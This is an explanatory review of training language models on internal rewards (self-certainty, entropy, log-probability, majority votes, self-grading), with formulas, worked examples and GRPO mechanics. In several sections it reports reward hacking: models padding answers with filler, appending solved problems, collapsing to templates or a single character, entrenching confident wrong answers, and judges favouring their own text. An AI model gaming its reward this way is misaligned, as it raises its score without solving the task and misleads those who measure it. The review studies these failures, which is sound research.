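# Training language models with rewards from their own confidence and consistency

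## Background on labels, rewards and policy optimisation

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually comes from outside the model, either from people who compare answers or from a list of correct ones. Since about 2025, a growing number of methods have taken the score from the model itself. They reward an answer because the model produced it with high confidence, or because most of the model's other attempts at the same question ended in the same answer. Such an *internal reward* needs no human label, reference answer or outside checker. However, its accuracy depends on what the model already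 knows, so it can reward wrong answers that the model gives confidently and consistently.

### Probabilities, sampling and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different texts. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most probable token. One complete output is a *response*. For a maths problem, it usually consists of some lines of reasoning and a final answer.

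The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long response is very improbable. The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that end in it, which can be large. People who say that a model "favours" an answer normally mean that this sum is large.

Suppose a model has to complete "17 + 28 =" and puts all its weight on three tokens: 0.7 on 45, 0.2 on 35 and 0.1 on 55. *Entropy* measures how spread out these numbers are:

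H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here the entropy is 1.16 bits. For three tokens, it can range from zero, when one token has all the probability, to 1.58 bits, when each has a third. Low entropy means high confidence. If training moved the probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would drop to 0.16 bits.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ)

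The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It also depends on their order. Between the example and a uniform distribution over the same three tokens, it is 0.43 bits in one direction and 0.47 in the other. Researchers use it to measure how far a model's predictions are from uniform, which is another gauge of confidence, and how far a model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself.

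If we swap two of the probabilities, so that the model puts 0.7 on 35 and 0.2 on 45, it favours a wrong sum. The entropy is still 1.16 bits, and the divergences from uniform are also unchanged, because these quantities depend on the probabilities but not on which token has the highest one.

### How a score changes a model

Most of the methods at issue use a *policy gradient*, "policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for the model under training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, presents the update as a product of two factors. Written for a whole response y to a prompt x, it is

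Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and π(y | x) for the probability the model gives to the response. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. Ψ is a single number that expresses how good y was. If Ψ is positive the parameters move in that direction, and if it is negative they move the other way. The training loop samples some responses, scores them, updates the parameters, and then samples again from the changed model.

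The raw reward is a poor choice for Ψ. If rewards are 0 or 1, a bad response produces no update, and a good one gets the same weight whether the problem was trivial or nearly impossible. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, write the result as A = R − b and call it the *advantage*. If two responses earn 1 and 0 and the baseline is 0.5, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely. A baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces noise in the update without changing its expected value. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of the experiments on internal rewards, uses the mean reward of a *group* of responses to the same prompt as its baseline.

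To limit drift, many set-ups penalise the KL divergence between the model and a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning. Lambert observes that this penalty has become less common in work on reasoning, where many implementations omit it entirely. Omitting it is easier to justify when the rewards come from a reliable answer key.

### Where the score comes from

For chat assistants, the classic source of rewards is human preference. People read alternative responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices and use it to score responses. Lambert estimates that collecting these data iteratively costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and his example of a smaller contract, delivered over six weeks, costs about $500,000. He also points out that the chosen response is often only better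 than the alternatives shown and may, like them, be wrong.

Mathematics and programming allow stricter checks, because a program can compare the final answer with a known correct one or run the code against tests. A reward for matching a known correct answer is called a *gold reward*, and most experiments on internal rewards use it as the comparison. Liu and colleagues credit checkable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning. In their table, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with such rewards, scores 71.0 on a hard mathematics contest, against 39.2 for DeepSeek-V3, the baseline.

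But someone has to supply the correct answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call dependence on manual labels costly and inefficient, especially for large or complex tasks. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields, reliable answers become harder for anyone to provide, even with more money. If a model could grade its own answers, training could continue on problems nobody has solved.

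He and colleagues sort existing internal rewards into those that measure the model's certainty within a response and those that measure agreement across several responses. The agreement rewards grew out of a 2022 finding, described in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), that sampling many lines of reasoning and taking the most common final answer improves accuracy without training. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, uses the most common answer as the label for training and rewards responses that reach it.

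A reward can be external even if it needs no human labels. Compilers and proof checkers, for example, can check a model's output without annotators, but He and colleagues class them separately from internal rewards because their results do not depend on the model's confidence in that output.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Training a classifier on its own confidence dates back at least twenty years. The early work was in *semi-supervised learning*, where a few examples have labels and many do not. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) trained a classifier to fit the labelled examples while keeping the entropy of its predictions low on the unlabelled ones, with a weight λ on the entropy term. If the classes form well-separated clusters, a good boundary between them passes through regions with few examples, so few examples should leave the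 classifier undecided.

They stated that unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels without an assumption of this kind. In simulations with two overlapping clusters, their method averaged 14.1% error, compared with 14.9% for the same type of classifier trained on the labelled examples alone and 10.4% with every label known. They then deliberately violated the assumption by running the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. The method did no harm, because cross-validation set λ close to zero. That safeguard requires labelled examples, which are not available in a run that uses only internal rewards.

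Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, simplified the idea further. For each unlabelled image, training treats the class to which the network assigns the highest probability as the true label, and this choice is recalculated at every update. Lee showed that this amounts to entropy minimisation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 600 true labels, the method cut the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee also found that giving these *pseudo-labels* too much weight disturbs learning even on the labelled data, so he started their weight at zero and raised it slowly. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, by Laine and Aila, replaced the single prediction with a consensus of the network's predictions from different stages of training and under different distortions of the input, an approach similar in spirit to a majority vote.

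Pseudo-labelling is prone to *confirmation bias*, which in this literature means over-fitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Naive pseudo-labelling gave 11.40% error with 4,000 true labels and 52.44% with 500. A network trained on the 500 labels alone reached 43.64%. The last two figures come from somewhat different set-ups, but they suggest that the pseudo-labels did more harm than good. Two changes together reduced the error to 13.68%: mixup, which restrains confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels, and a guarantee of at least 16 truly labelled images in each batch of 100. Either change alone left the error above 32%. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also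 reports that confirmation bias worsens as true labels become scarcer. Training with internal rewards uses no true labels, but it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, unlike a freshly initialised image classifier.

Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was about images it misclassified, and found that this certainty rose steeply during naive training. Their measure, which they used to diagnose a problem, was the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's prediction. Apart from an additive constant, this equals the KL divergence from uniform that later work on language models calls *self-certainty*, averages over the tokens of a response and uses as a reward. Training a language model on self-certainty maximises it for all predictions, including wrong ones, because the training procedure has no information about which are wrong.

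Both the old and the new methods assume that a model is more likely to be right when it is confident. This is often a fair assumption for a competent model, but it can still fail on a particular problem. *DE-Venus* (2026), which implements several confidence rewards, acknowledges that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem with majority voting, and borrow the term "confirmation bias" for cases where the consensus is a plausible wrong answer.

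### Entrenchment and collapse

*Reward hacking* is training that raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. With internal rewards it can take two different forms, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

Suppose a model trains on 100 problems. On 70 of them, its most common answer is correct and appears in 60% of its responses. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and the correct answer appears in only 30% of its responses. One of these 30 problems is to find the number of positive divisors of 36. The correct answer is nine, but the model usually answers eight. Average accuracy over all responses is 51%.

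Suppose we now train the model on agreement until it always gives its most common answer to each problem. This concentration of probability on the answer that was already most likely is called *sharpening*. Accuracy rises to 100% on the 70 problems where that answer is correct and falls to zero on the other 30, including the one about divisors, where the model now always answers "eight". Sharpening towards a wrong answer is called *entrenchment*. Here it happens on 30 problems, even though average accuracy rises by 19 points to 70%.

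If training instead drifts until the model answers "0" to every problem, agreement is perfect and the reward is at its maximum, but accuracy falls to almost zero, even on the 70 problems the model used to handle well. This is *collapse*, a general breakdown in which the internal reward stays high or rises while accuracy falls across problems. Someone who tracks only average accuracy will notice collapse but can miss entrenchment.

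Collapse is easy to find in practice. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a small general-purpose model trained on science questions got worse after a sharp spike in its majority-vote reward, and that training on self-certainty broke down completely. A maths-specialised model of the same size stayed stable under majority voting. Some authors use "collapse" more loosely than the definition above, to mean a loss of variety in the model's solutions, which need not lower accuracy.

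### Models and benchmarks

A *base model* has only learned to continue text. An *instruction-tuned* model has been trained further, on example answers and often on human preferences, to respond to requests. This difference affects results, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to stop or to put its answer in the place the grader checks. Many of the experiments use small open models from Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama series. A label such as 1.7B gives a model's number of parameters in billions.

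A handful of problem sets recur:

- GSM8K: about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH500: 500 problems from a larger collection of school competition mathematics.
- AMC: problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the contests through which students qualify for the AIME.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, much harder, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 and 30 problems a year.
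- LiveCodeBench: programming problems gathered continuously from contest sites, so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data.
- DAPO-17k: some 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers, which researchers use for training.

On a test set as small as one year's AIME, one problem accounts for more than three percentage points of the score. Researchers therefore tend to sample many responses per problem and average the results; He et al. sample 32. This average rises when a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve most of the time, as in the invented example, even if it has not learned to solve any new ones.

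According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which label-free training works are unsettled. Part of the difficulty is detecting when the majority answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the noise caused by voting with too few samples and the bias that remains when the model's true majority answer is wrong. More samples reduce the noise, but Wang and colleagues argue that the bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Useful experiments therefore need known correct answers, which researchers withhold from training and use only to measure accuracy. These experiments can test whether training a model on its own majority answers makes the wrong ones permanent and, if so, whether the damage stays on those problems or spreads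 to problems it used to get right.

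## How a model's confidence and agreement are turned into rewards

Training a model on its own confidence requires reducing each response, often several hundred tokens long, to one score based on the model's next-token probabilities. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) gives the methods a common form, in which a local measure assigns a value to each token position and a second function combines these values into the reward. The local measure can use the whole distribution over the vocabulary or only the probability of the token the model generated.

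Such rewards are measured at each token, and many papers call them "token-level", but most methods average the values into one number and apply it to the whole response during training. A low-confidence step in an otherwise confident solution therefore gets the same credit as the steps around it.

In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in a response y to a prompt x, V is the vocabulary size, and pₜ is the model's distribution at position t. Logarithms are natural, so entropies are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

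### Self-certainty

Self-certainty is the average divergence between a uniform distribution U and the model's predictions:

r(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ D(U‖pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

It is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability at every position. It has no upper limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero.

Kang, Zhao and Song introduced self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) as a way to choose the best of N sampled responses to a question. Of the measures they compared, those based on KL divergence were best at separating correct responses from incorrect ones, and gave the best accuracy at larger N. They argue that a plain average works because an early mistake lowers the model's confidence in the steps that follow, even if those steps contain no further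 error. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) then made self-certainty the only reward in a training method called Intuitor, which performed nearly as well in mathematics as training on gold rewards.

Selecting responses by a score is less risky than training on it. At worst, selection picks a bad response that the model would have written anyway, whereas training makes any text that raises the score more common, whether or not it helps solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the base model. Around the hundredth update, the model learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when they computed the reward with the model being trained.

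Even so, the live version is not safe. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that training on self-certainty alone ended with the model producing templates of about 100 tokens, with almost no entropy left in its predictions. Intuitor, by contrast, usually produced longer responses than training on gold rewards did. So the formula does not determine whether responses get longer or shorter. An average rewards predictable text, and different models probably have different easy ways of producing it.

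### Negative entropy

A more direct choice is to reward low entropy. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, do this in a method called RENT:

r(x, y) = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

The highest possible reward is zero, which a response earns if the model was completely sure of every token. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, use the same quantity in one version of their method, EM-RL, but sum the entropies without dividing by T. Later papers often print the EM-RL reward as an average, which is a substantive change.

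Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, and the model then adds 100 more that repeat what it has already written, at 0.02 nats each. The summed reward falls from −50 to −52, because a sum penalizes every extra token, including the tokens of a useful check. The averaged reward rises from −0.5 to −0.26, so the model can increase it by adding filler.

Experiments with the average support this. Zhao and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself. Within a few updates, the model was producing the same character whatever the prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-3B first reached about the same accuracy as it did with self-certainty, but its accuracy then declined steadily while its responses got longer. A study by He and colleagues also found that training with entropy rewards eventually led to repetitive text. Agarwal and colleagues report good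 results with EM-RL, but they used the sum rather than the average, added a small penalty for drifting from the original model, and used a validation set to stop each run early.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also measured how accuracy correlates with confidence in different parts of a response. The correlation was strongest for the last few tokens, especially those of the final answer, and there was little correlation for early tokens. RENT nevertheless averages confidence over all tokens, so in a long response most of the reward comes from positions where confidence is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

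Entropy and self-certainty both depend on the distribution at a position, not on the token sampled from it. If responses were one token long, every response to a prompt would earn the same score, and training would have no differences to learn from. In longer responses, a token affects the reward only through the model's confidence at later positions (and, if the reward is a sum over positions, through the number of tokens that follow). These rewards therefore favor tokens after which the model is confident about how to continue, even if the tokens themselves were unlikely.

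### A case where the two measures disagree

Entropy can also be written in terms of a divergence from uniform, with the arguments swapped: D(p‖U) = log V − H(p). He and colleagues therefore describe minimising entropy and maximising self-certainty as functionally similar. But the two measures can rank distributions in opposite orders of confidence, as two distributions over a four-token vocabulary show.

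| Distribution | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.5, 0.49, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.75 | 1.61 |
| Clear favourite | 0.9, 1/30, 1/30, 1/30 | 0.43 | 1.19 |

Entropy gives the model a higher confidence score in the case with a clear favourite, as most people would, but self-certainty gives it a higher score in the near tie, even though the model is almost equally likely to write either of two tokens.

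This happens because the two measures weight tokens differently. Entropy multiplies the logarithm of each token's probability by that probability, so tokens at 0.005 hardly count. Self-certainty weights every logarithm equally, and the logarithm is largest in size for the least likely tokens, so it mostly measures how little probability the model gives to tokens it is unlikely to choose. In the near tie, the two tokens at 0.005 supply 88% of the summed logarithms. Moving ten percentage points from the second token to the first, giving 0.6 and 0.39, raises self-certainty by only 0.01. Moving a quarter of a percentage point from a rare token to the first raises it by 0.17.

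The most likely tokens matter even less with a real vocabulary. Qwen2.5 has roughly 150,000 tokens, and in most positions only a handful are plausible continuations, each with a weight of about 1/150,000.

The labels in the literature do not help much here. Prabhudesai and colleagues call self-certainty "mode-seeking" and entropy "mode-covering". These terms suggest that self-certainty should favor a single peak, but in the example the distribution with two peaks has the higher self-certainty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) discusses EM-RL under self-certainty, although EM-RL's reward is an entropy.

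A theoretical result suggests that the choice of confidence measure matters little. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training to maximise self-certainty, average entropy or average log-probability reduces the model's entropy. Two of the three proofs assume a simplified model in which the probabilities for each context can be adjusted independently. The result concerns the overall direction of training. The three rewards could still favour different responses within a group, and which response is favoured determines whether a particular wrong answer gains probability.

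The experimental evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found self-certainty more stable than entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the two rewards on one 7B model and got similar accuracy on most benchmarks, but entropy did clearly better on AIME, where they trained and tested on the same 30 problems.

### Log-probability and whole-response probability

Other confidence rewards use only the tokens that the model actually wrote. Agarwal and colleagues' second version of EM-RL scores a response by its log-probability:

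r(x, y) = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) = log π(y | x)

They call this a trajectory-level entropy reward, because its average over many sampled responses equals the negative entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. Zhang and colleagues divide it by T to get the mean log-probability, and they mark the division as their own change. The method RLSC (reinforcement learning via self-confidence), in He and colleagues' catalogue, drops the logarithm and uses the probability itself:

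r(x, y) = Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) = π(y | x)

All of these rewards depend on which token is drawn. In the near tie above, the first token would score −0.69 and either of the rare ones −5.3. A response therefore scores higher the more expected its words are, so these rewards directly sharpen the model's distribution. A correct solution that uses an unusual method can easily score below a wrong solution that uses a routine one.

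The other problem is that longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token response has a log-probability of −2.1 and a raw probability of 0.12, while a 200-token response has a log-probability of −21 and a raw probability of less than one in a billion. The mean log-probability is about −0.11 for both. Taking the logarithm keeps the ranking of responses the same but changes the distances between their scores. With raw probabilities, nearly all responses of ordinary length score close to zero, and a single short one can score far above the rest.

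He and colleagues found that training on whole-response probability led to confident and overly brief answers. They suggested that a length-normalised version, such as the mean log-probability, would probably reduce the bias. Zhao and colleagues had tried something close to this. With the unnormalised log-probability as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's responses shrank quickly and its accuracy fell. With the mean log-probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses grew too long and training became unstable. The two runs used different models, so they are not a clean comparison, but the second shows that dividing by length does not solve the problem, because it introduces the same filler problem as averaged entropy.

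### The gap between the top two tokens

RLSF (reinforcement learning from self-feedback) ignores the reasoning and looks only at the final answer. For each token of the answer, it takes the gap between the most probable and the second most probable token. He and colleagues give the formula as

r(x, y) = (1/M) Σₜ [pₜ⁽¹⁾ − pₜ⁽²⁾]

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens, the superscripts mark the largest and second-largest probabilities, and M is a normalising constant. The near tie has a gap of 0.01 and the clear favourite a gap of 0.87, so here RLSF would agree with entropy. The approach fits Prabhudesai and colleagues' finding that confidence tracks accuracy best at the end of a response, and padding the reasoning with easy text does not directly raise the score.

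With RLSF, a wide gap may show only that the answer follows from the text before it, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. In the earlier example of counting the divisors of 36, a model that has just written "2 × 4 = 8" will put nearly all its probability on 8, and the gap will be about as wide as if it had correctly worked out 3 × 3 = 9. Unlike the other confidence rewards, RLSF also needs a way to find the answer in the response.

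### Where confidence is a poor guide

Even without length bias, a confidence reward would be of little use if confidence were unrelated to correctness. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a task about individual values, in which the model sees statements a person agrees with and predicts whether that person would agree with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely changed, scoring 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after three kinds of entropy minimisation. They suspect that the model's confidence reflects broad generalisations from its training data, which are of little help in predicting one person's views.

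Agarwal and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Its score on competition problems started at 40.6% and reached 41.0% or 41.6% after EM-RL, depending on the version. Training on the same number of problems with correct answers raised it to 52.0%, so the model had room to improve, but rewarding its confidence helped little. Their explanation is that Llama's confidence was unreliable because the model lacked some of the reasoning habits that Qwen models start with.

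### Agreement between answers

Agreement rewards avoid token probabilities. The most common one is the majority-vote reward of TTRL, which self-rewarded training (SRT), another method from 2025, also uses. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, set out the procedure. The software samples a number of responses to a question (32 in their own experiments), extracts a final answer from each, and counts. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, a*:

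r(x, y) = 1 if the answer in y is a*, otherwise 0

Suppose the model answers the question about the divisors of 36 eight times, and five responses give the answer eight while three give nine. The five receive a reward of 1 and the three receive 0. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the most common one, so a lucky guess and a careful derivation receive the same reward if they end in the same answer.

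As Zhao and colleagues point out, majority voting is really a plurality rule, so the winning answer may have well under half the votes. If eight responses split 3–2–2–1, the answer with three votes becomes the label, and the model trains on it exactly as it would on a unanimous answer.

A softer version of the majority-vote reward gives each response the fraction of the group that has the same answer. Agarwal and colleagues use this as a comparison method. In the five-to-three case, "eight" gets 0.625 and "nine" gets 0.375, so the gap between the two rewards shrinks when the vote is close. If answer a has probability p(a), the expected reward for a large group is Σ p(a)², while the expected reward under the majority vote is the largest p(a). With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these are 0.46 and 0.6. Both reach their maximum of 1 only when a single answer has all the probability, whether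 or not it is correct.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) extends the soft version to answers that differ in wording. Its method, EMPO, sorts the responses into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each response with the share of the group in its cluster:

r(x, y) = |C(y)| / G

Here C(y) is the cluster that contains y, and G is the size of the group. The aim is to reduce *semantic entropy*, which is entropy computed over meanings instead of tokens, so "Nine" and "there are 9 of them" count as agreement. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that a 7B base model rose from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

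The paper also acknowledges that a model could earn the reward by settling on confident wrong answers. As a precaution, EMPO leaves out questions whose semantic entropy is very high, because the responses vary widely, or very low, because they already agree. But it keeps questions on which a moderate majority of responses give the same wrong answer, because entropy does not depend on which answer is most common.

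Agreement can only be measured when software can compare the answers. Mathematics suits it because the answer is usually a number or a short expression. Two correct programs may share almost no lines, which is why Agarwal and colleagues reported no code generation results for their voting method. Prabhudesai and colleagues make the same point about long free-form answers. Clustering answers by meaning helps in some of these cases, but it requires a way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. If a second model decides, the reward depends partly on that model's judgement. Voting also takes more computation than a confidence score because it needs more than one response.

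A model can't raise its majority-vote reward by padding its responses or manipulating individual tokens. This is one reason, according to He and colleagues, that majority voting degraded more slowly in their runs than the entropy and probability rewards did. Majority-vote training can still collapse onto one answer for every question. Some later methods try to make such empty agreement harder by voting across paraphrases of a question or by comparing intermediate steps as well as final answers.

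A model can also be confident in each response while its responses disagree, or the reverse. For example, a model might choose between two first tokens with equal probability and then be certain of each of the next 199. The average entropy of each response is 0.0035 nats per token, which is close to perfect confidence, but if the two openings lead to different answers, two sampled responses disagree half the time. Conversely, a model that words its solutions in many different ways but always reaches the same number has modest token-level confidence and total agreement. A wrong answer has to be common to become entrenched under a vote, but under a confidence reward it may be enough that the model writes it fluently.

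### The model as its own judge

Another approach is to ask the model in plain language how good its responses are. He and colleagues leave such methods out of their classification because those methods target general tasks without checkable answers. The approach is older than the rewards above and has a different failure mode.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a few thousand requests with answers written by people. They also trained it on examples of grading. An already fine-tuned version of the model wrote the justifications and scores for these examples, and they kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as human annotators had. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each out of five, using a written list of criteria. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair,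 and direct preference optimisation trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one. The improved model then repeated the process, writing and grading new responses.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a stronger model, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and to 20.4% after a second. The model also became a slightly better judge, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. However, the average response grew from about 1,100 characters to more than 2,500, and GPT-4 is known to favour longer responses when judging, so part of the rise in win rate may be due to length. Unlike Intuitor and TTRL, the method also depends on labels, because it starts from human answers and rankings, though the later rounds used none.

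Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, later used models as judges to rate summaries written by the models themselves, by other models and by people. The models tended to rate their own summaries higher even where human readers saw no difference in quality. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, the models' preference for it rose or fell with that ability.

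This bias matters less when one model writes all the candidates, as in Yuan and colleagues' set-up, because every response is then the judge's own. A more relevant finding, from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), is that models gave higher ratings than people did to text with low *perplexity*, whether or not the judge had written it. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, so text has low perplexity when the judge assigns its tokens high probability on average. To the extent that this finding holds, a written grade partly duplicates the mean log-probability reward, including its bias towards familiar phrasing.

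### Labels chosen for mutual coherence

The rewards so far treat each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement between the answers to different questions. They take a set of unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to maths problems that are either right or wrong, and search for the set of labels that fits together best. The score for a labelled set D is

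U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without example i) − I(D)

The first term measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ from all the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two solutions to the same problem that reach different answers but are both labeled "correct". α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the search could label every example "correct", which would make each label easy to predict from the others.

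The search starts with a few random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The final labels serve as pseudo-labels for ordinary fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning at this stage.

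Fine-tuning on these labels did about as well as fine-tuning on the true ones at checking GSM8K solutions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It did better than fine-tuning on labels from paid annotators at judging which of two chat responses is better. These results are strong for a method that is given no labels. TruthfulQA is a harder test than arithmetic because the popular answer is often wrong.

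Wen and colleagues report two limits. The method needs to fit many examples into the model's context at once, which rules out long inputs, and it works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show the second limit, they invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether the method could recover it from unlabelled pairs of poems. It did no better than chance, since nothing in the model singled out that way of sorting poems over countless others. The method would also have difficulty with systematic mistakes. If the model misapplies the same rule in every problem of a certain type, the wrong labels predict one another well and create no contradictions, so the search has no basis for rejecting them.

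## How group-relative policy optimisation uses these rewards

Most studies of internal rewards use GRPO to update the model from those rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that uses less memory. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline instead. As Lambert points out, GRPO therefore holds two models in memory (the one being trained and a frozen reference copy), while PPO holds three.

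### One update

For each prompt x in a batch, the software samples G responses from the current model and gives each one a reward rᵢ. It subtracts the group's mean reward μ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ to get the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

It then changes the parameters θ so as to increase

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ ]

averaged over the prompts in the batch. The remaining symbols are:

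- Tᵢ, the number of tokens in response i;
- ρᵢₜ, the probability the model now gives to token t of response i, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response;
- ε, a small number that sets how far this ratio can usefully move, with clip(·) replacing any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearest end of the range;
- Dᵢₜ, an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token, equal to q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's;
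- β, the weight of this penalty.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability increases J only until the probability reaches 0.6. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases J only until the probability reaches 0.4. Clipping only matters when training makes several updates from the same responses. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made one update from them, so every ratio was 1.

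The internal reward enters this procedure only through rᵢ. With a gold reward, rᵢ is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues replaced this value with the response's self-certainty and used the same hyperparameters for both kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues did the same with three confidence scores, using groups of eight.

### A vote among eight responses

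The majority-vote reward is the easiest to follow through the formula. If k of the G responses give the most common answer, μ is k/G and σ is √(k(G − k))/G. Each majority response then has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and every other response has −√(k/(G − k)). For eight responses this gives:

| Split of answers | Advantage of each majority response | Advantage of each other response | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
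| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 6–2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 5–3 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 3–2–2–1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |

When all the answers in a group agree, every reward equals the mean, so the group produces no update. Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, σ, to avoid dividing zero by zero. In other groups, the advantages sum to zero, so if only one answer disagrees with the majority, its negative advantage is as large as all the positive advantages combined.

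Suppose a model is asked how many divisors 36 has, and seven responses answer 8 while one correctly answers 9. Each wrong response gets +0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65. A gold reward, based on the answer key, would reverse these signs and so produce exactly the opposite update. The penalty on the correct response is about twice what it would be if three of the eight responses were correct, so a correct answer is penalised more heavily the rarer it is in the group.

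Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a compact result about the size of these updates. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, the update from one group with 0/1 rewards is

g = σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

where s̄₊ is the average gradient of log π(y | x) over the responses with reward 1, and s̄₋ is the average over those with reward 0. The direction is a contrast between the two sets of responses, and σ sets its length. Bay and Yearick had answer keys in mind, but the proof uses only the fact that rewards are 0 or 1, so it holds for votes as well. A 5–3 split produces a larger update than a 7–1 split (0.48 against 0.33, for the same contrast), even though the lone dissenter in the 7–1 group has the largest individual advantage.

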